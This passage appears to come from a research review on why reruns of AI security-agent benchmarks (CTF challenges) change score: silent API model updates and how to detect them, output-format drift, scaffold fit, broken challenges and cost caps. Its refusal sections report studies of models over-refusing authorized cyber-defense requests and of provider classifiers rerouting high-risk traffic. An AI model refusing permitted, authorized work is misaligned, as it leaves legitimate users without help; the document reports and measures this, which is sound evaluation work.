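An invented example with two tokens and four requests in each period shows the calculation:

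| | Token "X" | Token "It" |
|---|---|---|
| March requests | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −1.20, −1.22, −1.18, −1.20 |
| March average | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| June requests | −0.60, −0.62, −0.58, −0.60 | −1.00, −1.02, −0.98, −1.00 |
| June average | −0.60 | −1.00 |

S = (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15

The researcher uses a permutation test to check whether an S of 0.15 is more than ordinary fluctuation. If the endpoint has not changed, the labels "March" and "June" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should often give an S of at least 0.15. The researcher pools the eight requests, splits them into two new groups of four and recalculates S. For example, swapping the last March request with the first June request lowers S to 0.075.

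There are 70 ways to split eight requests into two groups of four. Only the original split and the same split with the labels reversed give an S of 0.15 or more. The p-value is the share of splits with an S at least as large as the original's, here 2/70, or about 0.03. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the researcher would conclude that the endpoint changed. With larger samples there are too many splits to list, so the test uses a random selection of them.

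Chauvin and colleagues evaluated the method on 290 versions of five small open models, altered by fine-tuning, deleting some of the weights or adding random noise. The test could detect changes as small as a single weight update from one example in ordinary fine-tuning. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less.

The measure of accuracy was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test that repeatedly asks 100 algebra questions. The confidence intervals overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but log-probability tracking is much cheaper. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly requests costs $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with algebra questions.

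The main restriction is access to log probabilities. On OpenRouter, which offers models from many providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them. Providers can also interfere unintentionally. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there, although its own API still allowed them.

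### What hourly checks found

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers, sending a request every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models. The other three included one on xAI's grok-4 and one on GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure.

The count is probably low, because the researchers set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms. They compared each day's 24 requests with the next day's, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically differed by a factor of about 2.7. The invented endpoint above would not have been flagged, since its S of 0.15 is far below 1.0.

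None of the 37 has a confirmed cause. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Monitoring found no suspected changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 showed none between June and December 2025. This is some reassurance for baselines that use OpenAI's models, but the endpoints were observed for only 6.9 years in total. If changes occur at a steady rate, seeing none in that time is still compatible with up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year (at 95% confidence).

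The result seems to conflict with Ristea and Mavroudis's finding that OpenAI's configuration code was too unstable to serve as a reference, even for dated snapshots. Both can be true if most configuration changes barely affect the output. The ten providers did not include Anthropic or Google, so the study has no comparable figures for Claude or Gemini.

### Tests that need only output text

For endpoints that don't return log probabilities, researchers have developed tests that use only the model's answers. They differ mainly in what they require:

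| Test | What the tester needs | Earlier sample required? | Number of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | Yes | 10 per sample in the lab tests |
| B3IT | Control over temperature | Yes | Usually under 1,500 to find suitable prompts |
| Behavioral fingerprints | Output text | Yes | 800 per fingerprint |
| Rank-based test | A local copy of the model | No | One per prompt |

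*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) presents Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which uses "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature near zero, a tiny change in the model is enough to break the tie. If the raw scores of two tied tokens move apart by 0.01, the probability of the leading token at temperature T, ignoring all other tokens, is 1/(1 + exp(−0.01/T)). At a temperature of 1 this is 50.2%, which is practically still a tie. At 0.001 it is 99.995%, so the second token almost never appears in the output.

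To find border inputs, the tester sends many random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. To check for a change later, the tester sends these prompts again and compares the new distribution of answers with the old one. On the same set of altered models, the method was about as accurate as log-probability tracking and cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method. It was also tried on 131 commercial endpoints. A serious drawback for new work is that the latest Claude models and GPT-6 Astra don't let users lower the temperature.

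Behavioral fingerprints have no such requirement. Leshin and colleagues send a fixed set of prompts, 800 short requests in all, and convert each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. For each prompt, they compare the old answers X with the new answers Y using the energy distance:

2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

The first term is twice the average distance between an old answer and a new one. The other terms subtract the average distance between two old answers and between two new ones. If the endpoint has not changed, old and new answers are no further apart than answers from the same period, so the result is close to zero. The researchers sum the distances for all prompts and apply a permutation test, as in log-probability tracking.

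In tests on self-hosted models, the monitor caught changes of model family, version, inference software or numerical precision at the next hourly check. Detecting a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks. In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change at the host Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. This is one of the few cases in which a provider has confirmed a change detected by outsiders.

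These methods all compare an endpoint with its own past, so they require a sample taken at the time of the original run. For open-weight models, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by comparing the endpoint with a local copy of the model. For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the endpoint and many from the local copy, then scores each answer by how high its tokens tend to rank in the local model's list of likely next tokens.

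If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 73 of 100 answers from the local model, its rank is 0.73. If the two models are the same, the ranks over many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a standard statistical test (Cramér–von Mises) checks whether they are. The prompts can be ordinary questions, so a dishonest host can't easily recognize the test and answer it with the genuine model. A researcher could use this test on the host behind a published open-weight baseline to check whether the endpoint matches the published weights now, but not whether it did when the baseline ran.

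*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) takes the simpler approach of comparing features of the writing, such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary, and shows that they can distinguish one model from another. Its samples were large, with 2,000 fictional reviews from each OpenAI model, so the method is less attractive for routine checks.

### Eighteen months of GPT models on a materials task

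Few researchers have rerun the same benchmark on commercial models over a long period. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti, 2026) did so in materials science. It repeatedly tested GPT models over 18 months, using the same prompts to predict the bandgap of the same compounds. Bandgap is a property that helps determine how well a material conducts electricity. The largest departure from a model's average error was 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a fine-tuned GPT model, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o.

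Venugopal and colleagues trace the 43% figure to November 20, 2024 and call it an undocumented update, but the OpenAI page they cite documents the release of a new snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-11-20. Their results identify the model only as "GPT-4o," so a reader can't tell whether an alias was redirected to the new snapshot or the researchers selected it by name. Either would be a change of version that a full model string could have revealed. The researchers recorded version strings, and publishing them beside each result would have resolved the question.

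The smaller variations are harder to interpret because they could reflect changes in serving, changes of snapshot or chance. The figures do not include the variation between two runs on the same day, which would show how much chance contributes. The study still shows that a published error figure for "GPT-4o" may be quite inaccurate a year later.

### A result that vanished within a month

One claim of a silent update concerns a dated snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which Liu (2026) used as a judge in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*. A second model answered questions using one of 11 prompting strategies, such as reasoning step by step, and GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a fixed strategy. A win raised the chance that the strategy would be used again, and a loss lowered it.

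Liu tested whether preferences learned on text tasks carry over to visual ones, using the measure γ = ‖w(T→V) − w(V)‖ / ‖w(V)‖. Here w(V) is the strategy weights after training on visual tasks alone, and w(T→V) is the weights after training on text first. A γ of zero means that training on text first made no difference to the weights.

In May 2026, γ averaged 1.176 over eight runs and was never below 0.738. In June, Liu repeated the experiment under the same model name, and γ was exactly zero in all eight runs. Liu concludes that "the only plausible explanation is a silent model update." The difference is too large to be chance (p < 0.0001), but this shows only that something changed between the two batches.

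A failure in the experiment's own pipeline fits the results better than a change in the judge's preferences. γ is exactly zero only if two separately trained sets of weights match to the last digit. A judge with new preferences would still produce wins and losses, and because the agent picks strategies at random, the two sets would differ at least slightly. If the judge's replies failed to arrive, or the script couldn't read them and skipped the update, the weights would never change and γ would be exactly zero.

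Other results in the paper also suggest such a failure. In a separate calibration test with GPT-4o, Liu found zero accuracy and no variation among the strategy weights, and excluded the result as a "data artifact." With other judges, γ was also split between zero and high values. With Alibaba's qwen-plus, γ was zero in 83% of 30 runs and averaged 0.187, so the other five runs must have averaged about 1.1, roughly as strong as GPT-4o in May. With DeepSeek's model judging its own answers, γ was zero in 29 of 30 runs and about 1.0 in the other. A gradual shift in a model's preferences would be unlikely to produce this split.

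Another possible cause is api2d, the proxy service used to send both GPT-4o batches to OpenAI. A proxy can break, return stale answers or send requests to a different model without any change at OpenAI. On June 27, Liu reran the experiment with the same snapshot name through another service, DMXAPI, and the effect returned, with γ at 0.986. A silent update would explain this only if OpenAI had changed the model and then changed it back within weeks, or if the two services had reached different versions.

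Liu describes the DMXAPI run as a replication on the official API, but writes in the paper's limitations that no official replication was attempted. A direct request to OpenAI during the June batch would have helped distinguish the proxy's effects from the model's. The judge's raw replies from June would be even more useful, because they would show whether GPT-4o was answering at all. Without them, the case is good evidence that a result can disappear under a fixed model name, but only weak evidence that OpenAI changed the model. Someone whose security agent solves nothing on a rerun should likewise read the transcripts before blaming the provider.

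### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic published an account of three faults that had degraded Claude's answers. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), one fault misrouted up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, and another inserted stray foreign characters into the output. The API had not changed. Chauvin and colleagues note that the faults went undetected for weeks.

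A 16% error rate could do more damage to an agent than to a chatbot, because an agent makes many requests in each attempt. If each request had an independent 16% chance of getting a bad response, an attempt with 30 requests would have a 99.5% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.84³⁰). If the system instead kept each conversation on the same server, about 16% of attempts would be affected, each from start to finish. A researcher who ran a baseline in those weeks would have measured a faulty service, and a later rerun might score higher only because Anthropic had repaired it. This is a good reason to record run dates even when the model string includes a date.

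Chishti and colleagues also report a possible unannounced model change. A database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test on one day and failed one the next. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, through the web interface, so chance is at least as good an explanation. They cite the fall in GPT-4's coding results between March and June 2023 as drift without a version change, but the study that reported the fall compared two different versions.

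### What a detected change means for a security score

A researcher who detects a change still doesn't know whether the agent will solve more challenges, fewer or the same number. Some changes are almost certainly harmless. For example, at the host Chutes, Chauvin and colleagues' monitor flagged a model whose probabilities had stayed the same while the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial edit to the tokenizer (the software that converts between text and tokens). Parasail's hardware switch may not have affected any benchmark score either. The size of S doesn't show whether the agent's score will change, because it measures how differently the model responds to the letter "x", which has little to do with the model's ability to exploit a web server.

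Every test described here could also show no change even though the baseline's score had fallen sharply. This is a particular risk in security work because providers run classifiers to detect misuse, and a stricter classifier could block an agent's attempt to write an exploit while allowing harmless prompts. One precaution is to add the opening messages of a few benchmark challenges to the test prompts and save the answers from each run. A rise in refusals would then be visible before anyone paid for the full benchmark.

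## How a model update raises or lowers a security score

A model update changes a security score by changing what the agent does during its attempts. The new model may know more about security, keep trying for longer, format its replies differently or refuse some of the work. The solve rate combines all of these effects, but transcripts can often separate them. (Contamination and the effect of model prices on a cost cap can also move a score, and the next section covers both.)

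### Coding skill and security knowledge

The simplest explanation for a higher score is that the new model is better at finding weaknesses and writing exploits. Udeshi and colleagues came close to isolating this effect in D-CIPHER by keeping the stronger model as Planner and Auto-prompter but giving the Executors a weaker model from the same family. When Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet as Executor, the share of NYU CTF Bench solved fell from 19.0% to 13.0%. When GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-4o, it fell from 10.5% to 6.5%. The stronger model still wrote the plans, so most of the loss presumably came from the weaker model carrying them out less well.

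A more skilled agent usually takes a sound approach early in the transcript. D-CIPHER's successful attempts took fewer rounds than its failed ones, although this may also mean that it solved only the easier challenges.

Gaps in a model's knowledge can also waste an agent's steps. *HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would, on 36 web-security challenges. Some agents found a service on port 6080 and launched the wrong program because they mistook it for ordinary remote-desktop software, when it was a version that runs in a web browser. A model that could distinguish the two would have avoided those steps.

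### Persistence

Some models stop long before they reach the limits on an attempt. The table shows how D-CIPHER's 200 attempts with each model ended, with counts calculated from the percentages Udeshi and colleagues give.

| Model | Solved | Gave up | Hit cost cap | Ran out of rounds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 | 45 | 105 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 145 | 14 | 12 | 8 |
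| GPT-4 Turbo | 13 | 153 | 31 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 137 | 0 | 46 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5 | 124 | 66 | 1 | 4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually ran until it used up its budget, while the other four models gave up in 62% to 77% of attempts. Udeshi and colleagues think Claude's persistence probably helped it with challenges that take many rounds. Their cost figures suggest the benefit was limited, since Claude's successful attempts cost $0.52 on average, compared with $2.06 for all attempts. Most of the extra spending therefore went on challenges it never solved.

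Ren and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their 36 challenges with different step limits. It solved 4 with a limit of 15 steps, 4 with 50 and 6 with 100. An update that makes a model more persistent may therefore change the outcome of many runs from "gave up" to "hit cost cap" while barely changing the score.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the give-up tool on 10 of the 19 web challenges but on only 35 of the other 181. Udeshi and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker web skills, which fits the model's low web score. But a model could also give up because it objects to the task, and only the text before the call would show that.

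### Tool calls

A scaffold can run a command only if the model requests it in the right form. Llama 3.1 405B sometimes wrote these requests with faulty syntax, so the D-CIPHER scaffold treated them as ordinary text and ran nothing. The retries used up rounds, which helps explain why Llama ran out of rounds 46 times, compared with 16 times for the other four models combined.

Gemini 1.5 Flash called functions that did not exist, such as "decode" and "strip", and the run ended with an error. It also started radare2, an interactive reverse-engineering program, then sent radare2 commands to the ordinary command line, which couldn't interpret them. GPT-4 Turbo made similar mistakes.

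An agent that calls a missing tool to decode a string may well have chosen the right next step, so the failed call doesn't show that the model lacked the security knowledge. A successor that makes the same decisions but calls tools correctly would score higher. Researchers can check for this by counting parsing errors, calls to missing tools and replies that trigger no action in the old and new transcripts.

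Such failures can also change which version of an agent the researchers are testing. D-CIPHER's Auto-prompter often ran commands until it used up its rounds without producing a prompt, even after a final reminder. D-CIPHER then fell back on a standard template, so those attempts tested the agent without a generated prompt. If a newer model finishes this step more often, a rerun will also use generated prompts in more attempts than the original run did.

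### Output format and the 2023 study of GPT-4

The best-known study of model updates, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on a range of tasks. Two of GPT-4's results attracted particular attention.

Chen and colleagues gave 50 easy programming problems to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4, asked for code only, and submitted the replies unedited to an automatic judge. The success rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June snapshot had started to put triple backquotes around its code, which chat programs use to display a code block but which Python can't run. When the researchers removed the extra text, the score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The update therefore looks like a loss of 42 points or a gain of 18, depending on whether the scoring software removes the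 extra text.

A security agent can fail in the same way if its scaffold saves the model's reply directly as a script. The failure would appear as a syntax error at the start of every script, whatever the challenge. Chishti and colleagues saw several format changes in a small manual test of Claude versions, including Claude Sonnet 4 writing JavaScript where the prompt called for Python and Claude Opus 4.5 wrapping its output in extra metadata.

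The other result concerned prime numbers. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. In the revised version it fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The difference comes from the choice of questions. All 500 numbers in the first version were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer, and the revision added 500 composite numbers. The revised data show how the figures fit together:

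| GPT-4 snapshot | 500 primes | 500 composites | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June snapshot called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so it was wrong about nearly every prime and right about nearly every composite. The first version of the test used only primes and therefore captured only the snapshot's failures.

### Changed behavior or lost capability

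The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised this objection to the first version in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They tested the snapshots on 500 composite numbers, leaving out any with a factor below 30 so that the models could not use shortcuts. The March snapshot of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June snapshot almost always guessed "composite". Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study had measured a change in behavior and gave no evidence of lost capability. They argued that a model acquires its capabilities in the long initial training, and that later fine-tuning strongly affects which of them it displays.

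Even the revised March score of 84% is weak evidence that GPT-4 could test for primes. About 67% of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, the range Chen and colleagues used, are divisible by 2 or 5. A model that called a number composite if its last digit showed it was divisible by 2 or 5, and prime otherwise, would also score about 84%. Chen and colleagues inspected eight of the March answers and found the reasoning mostly sound, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the model would list possible factors without dividing by them.

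Another task in the revised study gives better evidence of a real loss in performance. The task was to count the "happy numbers" in a short range, which requires repeatedly squaring and adding digits. GPT-4 scored 83.6% in March and 35.2% in June. The March snapshot wrote out its work, averaging about 2,160 characters per answer, while the June one averaged 10 despite an instruction to think step by step. Without that instruction, the March snapshot scored only 27.0%, so the written steps mattered. This is still compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because a different prompt might have led the June snapshot to write the steps and do as well as the March one.

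A security benchmark gives an agent no credit for an exploit that its model could have written but didn't, or that it wrote in a form the scaffold couldn't run. If a model update causes such failures, the lower score is a correct measurement of that scaffold with that model, but it doesn't show that the model has become worse at hacking. It also makes the old agent a poor baseline for judging another agent's design, since a new agent might win simply because its developers wrote their parser for the newer format. One way to check is to repair the old parser and rerun the challenges that failed. If the agent now solves them, the model already had the capability.

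An update can also fix a mismatch between a model's answers and the format an agent expects. Chen and colleagues tested an agent built with the LangChain software library on questions that require several facts. After model updates, its exact-match score rose from 1.2% to 37.8% with GPT-4 but fell from 22.8% to 14.0% with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 is a strong model, so the initial 1.2% suggests a problem with the form of its answers more than with its knowledge.

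### Scaffolds that suit one model better than another

A stronger model may do worse in a workflow that developers designed around an older one. Some of the best evidence comes from outside security. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested 57 agents on more than 2,400 scientific research problems. The paper reports that most of its specialized agents did worse with GPT-5 than with earlier models, while ReAct did much better. ReAct is a general agent that alternates reasoning with tool calls, much like the basic loop in security agents.

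The table compares each agent's score with GPT-5 to its best score with an earlier model. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Agent | Task | Best earlier score | With GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Running research code | 22.6 ± 11.1 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 41.1 ± 12.9 |
| Asta Code | Running research code | 16.3 ± 9.4 (GPT-4.1) | 13.5 ± 9.4 |
| Smolagents Coder | Running research code | 16.8 ± 9.6 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 3.6 ± 4.8 |
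| Asta DataVoyager | Data analysis | 31.1 ± 5.0 (o3) | 29.6 ± 4.9 |
| Asta Scholar QA | Answering from the literature | 87.7 ± 1.4 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 85.9 ± 1.6 |

The three agents with "Asta" in their names are the specialized ones, and their losses are all small enough that they could be due to chance. Asta Code's loss on the research-code task is about one problem out of 45. DataVoyager's loss may have nothing to do with its design, because ReAct also scored lower on data analysis with GPT-5 (30.5%) than with o3 (33.7%). Scholar QA was already near the top of the scale. The stronger finding is that Asta Code did not improve on a task where ReAct gained 18.5 points.

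Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for ReAct-style workflows, leaving it less able to adapt to others, but they did not test this. Smolagents Coder, a general agent with a more unusual interface, cost an average of $0.08 per research-code problem with GPT-5, while ReAct cost $0.59 with the same model. This gap may mean that Smolagents Coder was stopping early, which its transcripts could confirm.

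D-CIPHER's Auto-prompter shows a similar mismatch on security tasks. Removing it raised the number of binary-exploitation challenges solved from 5 to 11 of 39 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but lowered the number from 3 to 2 with GPT-4o. In one challenge, "slithery", Claude's Auto-prompter focused on a misleading encoded string and wrote a prompt that directed the other agents to the wrong variables. GPT-4o's result changed by only one challenge, but the gain with Claude is large enough that anyone rerunning D-CIPHER on a new model should test it both with and without the Auto-prompter.

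If the explanation for GPT-5 is right, reruns could favor simple baselines over elaborate ones. An old single-agent loop would benefit from a new model's tuning, while a system that divides the work among several agents might gain less.

### Newer Claude models on HackWorld

Newer models scored lower on the HackWorld security benchmark. Ren and colleagues took most of its 36 challenges from past CSAW competitions. They gave the agents three kinds of view: a screenshot, a screenshot with a text description of the interface, and a screenshot with numbered regions. The agents had 30 steps per challenge and a virtual machine with standard security tools.

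| Model | Solved with each view (of 36) | Attempts that used a security tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1, 2, 1 | 89–94% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4, 3, 4 | 58–72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 17–44% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2, 2, 1 | 19–44% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than both Claude 4 models with every view. Ren and colleagues attribute this to better planning and more selective tool use, and argue that newer or larger models are not necessarily better at web security. With so few successes, the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 could easily be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for Claude Sonnet 4's three zeros.

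Claude Sonnet 4 used no security tool in more than half of its attempts with any view. It may have planned poorly, ended attempts early, or declined to attack the site. Ren and colleagues' main analysis does not count refusals, so the scores alone don't show that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than its predecessor.

### Refusals

Shao and colleagues saw no refusals when they ran the original NYU baseline in 2024, but evaluators now have to check for them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorized cyber defense competition and found that the models refused 12.2% of requests. The rate was 6.6% for an open-source model, 10.2% for a frontier model and 19.5% for one with a stronger focus on safety. Switching models could therefore nearly triple refusals on the same tasks.

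These rates don't directly predict how many CTF points a model would lose, since the requests came from defenders and not from agents looking for flags. In the same study, the models refused requests containing attack-related vocabulary 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests without it, even when the user had stated that the work was authorized. Binary-exploitation challenges use this vocabulary constantly, so a stricter model might lose more points there than in cryptography.

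Running the benchmark in an isolated container probably doesn't prevent refusals. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) tested agents in simulated settings, such as hospitals and power grids, where its authors thought models should always refuse offensive work. Whether a model refused depended almost entirely on the wording of the request and hardly at all on the setting. If signs of a dangerous setting have so little effect on refusals, signs of a harmless exercise may have little effect too.

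*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts refusals on Cybench with software that flags a reply if it contains no tool call and matches a listed phrase expressing apology, inability or policy, or if the provider's content filter blocks it. The first refusal detected normally ends the attempt, which counts as a failure in pass@1. The refusal rate is 100R/N, where R is the number of failed attempts with a refusal and N is the total number of attempts.

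Suppose an agent makes three attempts at each of Cybench's 40 tasks and refuses in 12 of the 120 attempts. Without those refusals, its score might have been up to 10 percentage points higher, or no higher if the agent would have failed those attempts anyway. The 10% refusal rate is therefore an upper limit on the points lost to refusals, provided the software catches every refusal. The software can also flag messages that aren't refusals. D-CIPHER's agents sometimes stopped calling tools and asked for help because they were stuck, and a message like that could match the software's list of refusal phrases if it began with "I'm unable to".

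### Rerouted requests and restricted models

A provider can also intervene without refusing a request. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers screen requests to GPT-5.3-Codex for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at security work. A researcher who requested GPT-5.3-Codex could therefore get a score that partly reflects another model. OpenAI applied these safeguards as a precaution and wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached its "High" threshold for cybersecurity.

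*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), an independent guide, explains that the response log's "model" field shows which model answered, which reveals any rerouting. It adds that repeated flags can cause OpenAI to reroute every request from an account. On a benchmark, flags from the first 50 challenges could then lower the score on the next 150. Two runs of the same agent might score differently just because one came from a fresh account or took the challenges in another order.

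The user's level of access can also affect the score. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced a program that gives verified users more freedom for defensive work. In a later post, OpenAI explained how a user's access level affects GPT-5.5's outputs. Two groups can therefore report GPT-5.5 results obtained under different restrictions.

Sometimes the evaluator's version is a different model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*, OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on GPT-5.6 Sol, trained it to find unknown vulnerabilities and to refuse fewer risky requests, and made it available only through a vetted program. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports that in OpenAI's internal test of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% and the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed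 1.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2.0% with its system-level guardrails removed.

Removing the outer guardrails thus made almost no difference, and nearly all of the gap came from how OpenAI had trained the two models. The figures don't separate that training's effect on skill from its effect on refusals. They also measure completed requests, so they aren't CTF scores. "Tested without safeguards" is still an inadequate description, because it could mean the ordinary model without external filters or a model that OpenAI trained to refuse less, and the two differ by 93 points on this test.

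A baseline can reasonably use either a public endpoint, which shows what an agent can do for an ordinary customer, or a restricted version, which gives a better idea of what the model is capable of. But if the new agent ran on a restricted version and the baseline on the public one, the gap between their scores may come from access alone.

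## Restoring the benchmark, the agent software and the budget

A researcher can rerun the right snapshot with the right level of access and still get a different score if the challenges, the agent's software or the spending limit has changed since the original run. These have to match, or at least differ in known ways, before the researcher can attribute the difference to the model.

### Challenges that no longer work

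Many CTF challenges include a small server, and a missing file or a wrong network address can make the challenge unsolvable, however good the agent's model is. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Cyber-Zero*) found ten faulty challenges in NYU CTF Bench while testing models they had trained for security work. They fixed two by adding a missing server name to one and a missing container file to the other. They couldn't fix the other eight, which left 192 of the original 200.

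They also dropped 9 of the 100 challenges in an older benchmark, InterCode-CTF, mostly because the servers behind them had shut down. They found another fault in Cybench, but only in a copy that EnIGMA's developers had redistributed, which gave one challenge's server a name starting with "crypto" instead of "crypt". Two groups that report results on "Cybench" may therefore have run slightly different benchmarks.

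Lee and colleagues started from a copy of NYU CTF Bench with 210 challenges. They set aside 4 that they had used during development, found 26 that needed changes, and tested their agents on 180. According to their list of repairs, they rebuilt 10 of the 26, left 5 unchanged because the oddities seemed intentional, and could not rebuild 11. Removing only those 11 and the 4 development challenges would have left 195. The total is 180 only if they excluded all 26, so it is unclear whether they tested their agents on the rebuilt challenges.

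Only one challenge, "scp_terminal", is on both teams' lists of challenges beyond repair, and Lee and colleagues rebuilt three that Zhuo and colleagues had dropped. A paper therefore needs to list the challenges by name, because "NYU CTF Bench without the broken challenges" could refer to different sets.

The XBOW benchmark needed even more work. Dhakal and colleagues repaired about 40 of its 104 applications to run the full set. They published the patch, so others can test on the same version, but that version differs from the ones used for other papers' scores. A group that ran a broken application would have recorded a failure where the agent might have succeeded on the repaired version. One precaution is to run a known solution against every challenge before starting the agent.

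### The same count out of different totals

Dropping challenges changes the percentage even when the number solved stays the same. Lee and colleagues' best pairing, EnIGMA with GPT-4.1, solved 35 challenges:

35 of 180 = 19.4%

35 of 192 = 18.2%

35 of 200 = 17.5%

The gap between the first and last figures is 1.9 points, or almost four challenges on the full benchmark. In the last figure, all 20 missing challenges count as failures. This is right for a challenge that nobody can start, but not for one that another team repaired. Comparing the agents only on shared challenges, as suggested earlier, avoids the problem.

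Sometimes a paper's percentages are based on a different number of challenges than the paper states. Fan and colleagues describe NYU CTF Bench as 200 challenges, so every percentage should be a multiple of 0.5, but their results include 35.4% and 54.7%. Nearly all of their NYU percentages fit a total of 192, so they probably used a cleaned version like Zhuo and colleagues'. In that case, the NYU baseline's 35.4% with Kimi-K2.5 means 68 challenges, which would be 34.0% of 200.

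### What counts as a solved challenge

Udeshi and colleagues accepted a flag that appeared anywhere in D-CIPHER's conversation, while Lee and colleagues required the agent to submit it. Udeshi and colleagues consider false matches highly unlikely because flags are long and distinctive.

A match doesn't always mean the agent recognized the flag. Suppose a challenge hides the flag with a one-byte key, and the agent's script prints the results for all 256 possible keys. The flag is now in the transcript, so the agent passes under D-CIPHER's rule even if it overlooks the right line and gives up. Dhakal and colleagues also search the whole transcript, so the same could happen on XBOW. Applying one rule to both agents' saved transcripts removes the difference.

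### Dollar caps and turn limits

EnIGMA stopped working on a challenge after spending $3. Zhuo and colleagues built a successor, EnIGMA+, that stops after 40 turns instead, because a dollar cap gives a cheap model more turns than an expensive one. They also replaced the model-written summaries of long outputs with a simpler method. Running EnIGMA+ is therefore not a rerun of EnIGMA, even with the same model.

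The change of limit could matter a lot for EnIGMA. In Lee and colleagues' test, 58% of its failed attempts ended because they hit a cost cap of about $3, compared with 34% of D-CIPHER's. A turn limit also skews the comparison, because it favors a model that does more in each turn.

Dollar caps cause a particular problem in reruns, because prices differ between an old model and its successor. Dhakal and colleagues capped GPT-5 at $0.75 per challenge. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $14. Ignoring input, the same cap buys:

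GPT-5: $0.75 / $10 × 1,000,000 = 75,000 output tokens

GPT-5.2: $0.75 / $14 × 1,000,000 ≈ 53,600 output tokens

OpenAI's prices for new and cached input were also 40% higher for GPT-5.2, so the cap buys about 29% fewer tokens, whatever the mix. An agent that kept its old cap could therefore score lower with GPT-5.2 on long challenges even if the newer model were slightly better at them.

Dhakal and colleagues raised the cap to $1.50 for GPT-5.2, which more than offsets the higher prices. But their software enforced the cap using a placeholder price, so the runs may not have stopped at $1.50 in real prices. They later recalculated the costs from the recorded tokens, which corrects the accounting but can't show what the agent would have done with the intended budget.

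If the budgets were unequal, a researcher can apply the lower cap afterwards by counting only the challenges the agent solved for less than that amount. With a $5 cap, GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 104 XBOW challenges in each of two passes. Dhakal and colleagues calculate that it would still have solved 93 within $1.50 and 89 within $0.75, so the larger budget accounts for only a small part of its high score. This method assumes that the agent would have taken the same steps under the lower cap, and it can't be used to raise a cap. It also requires a record of each attempt's cost. Recording tokens and turns too would let later researchers match whichever limit they use.

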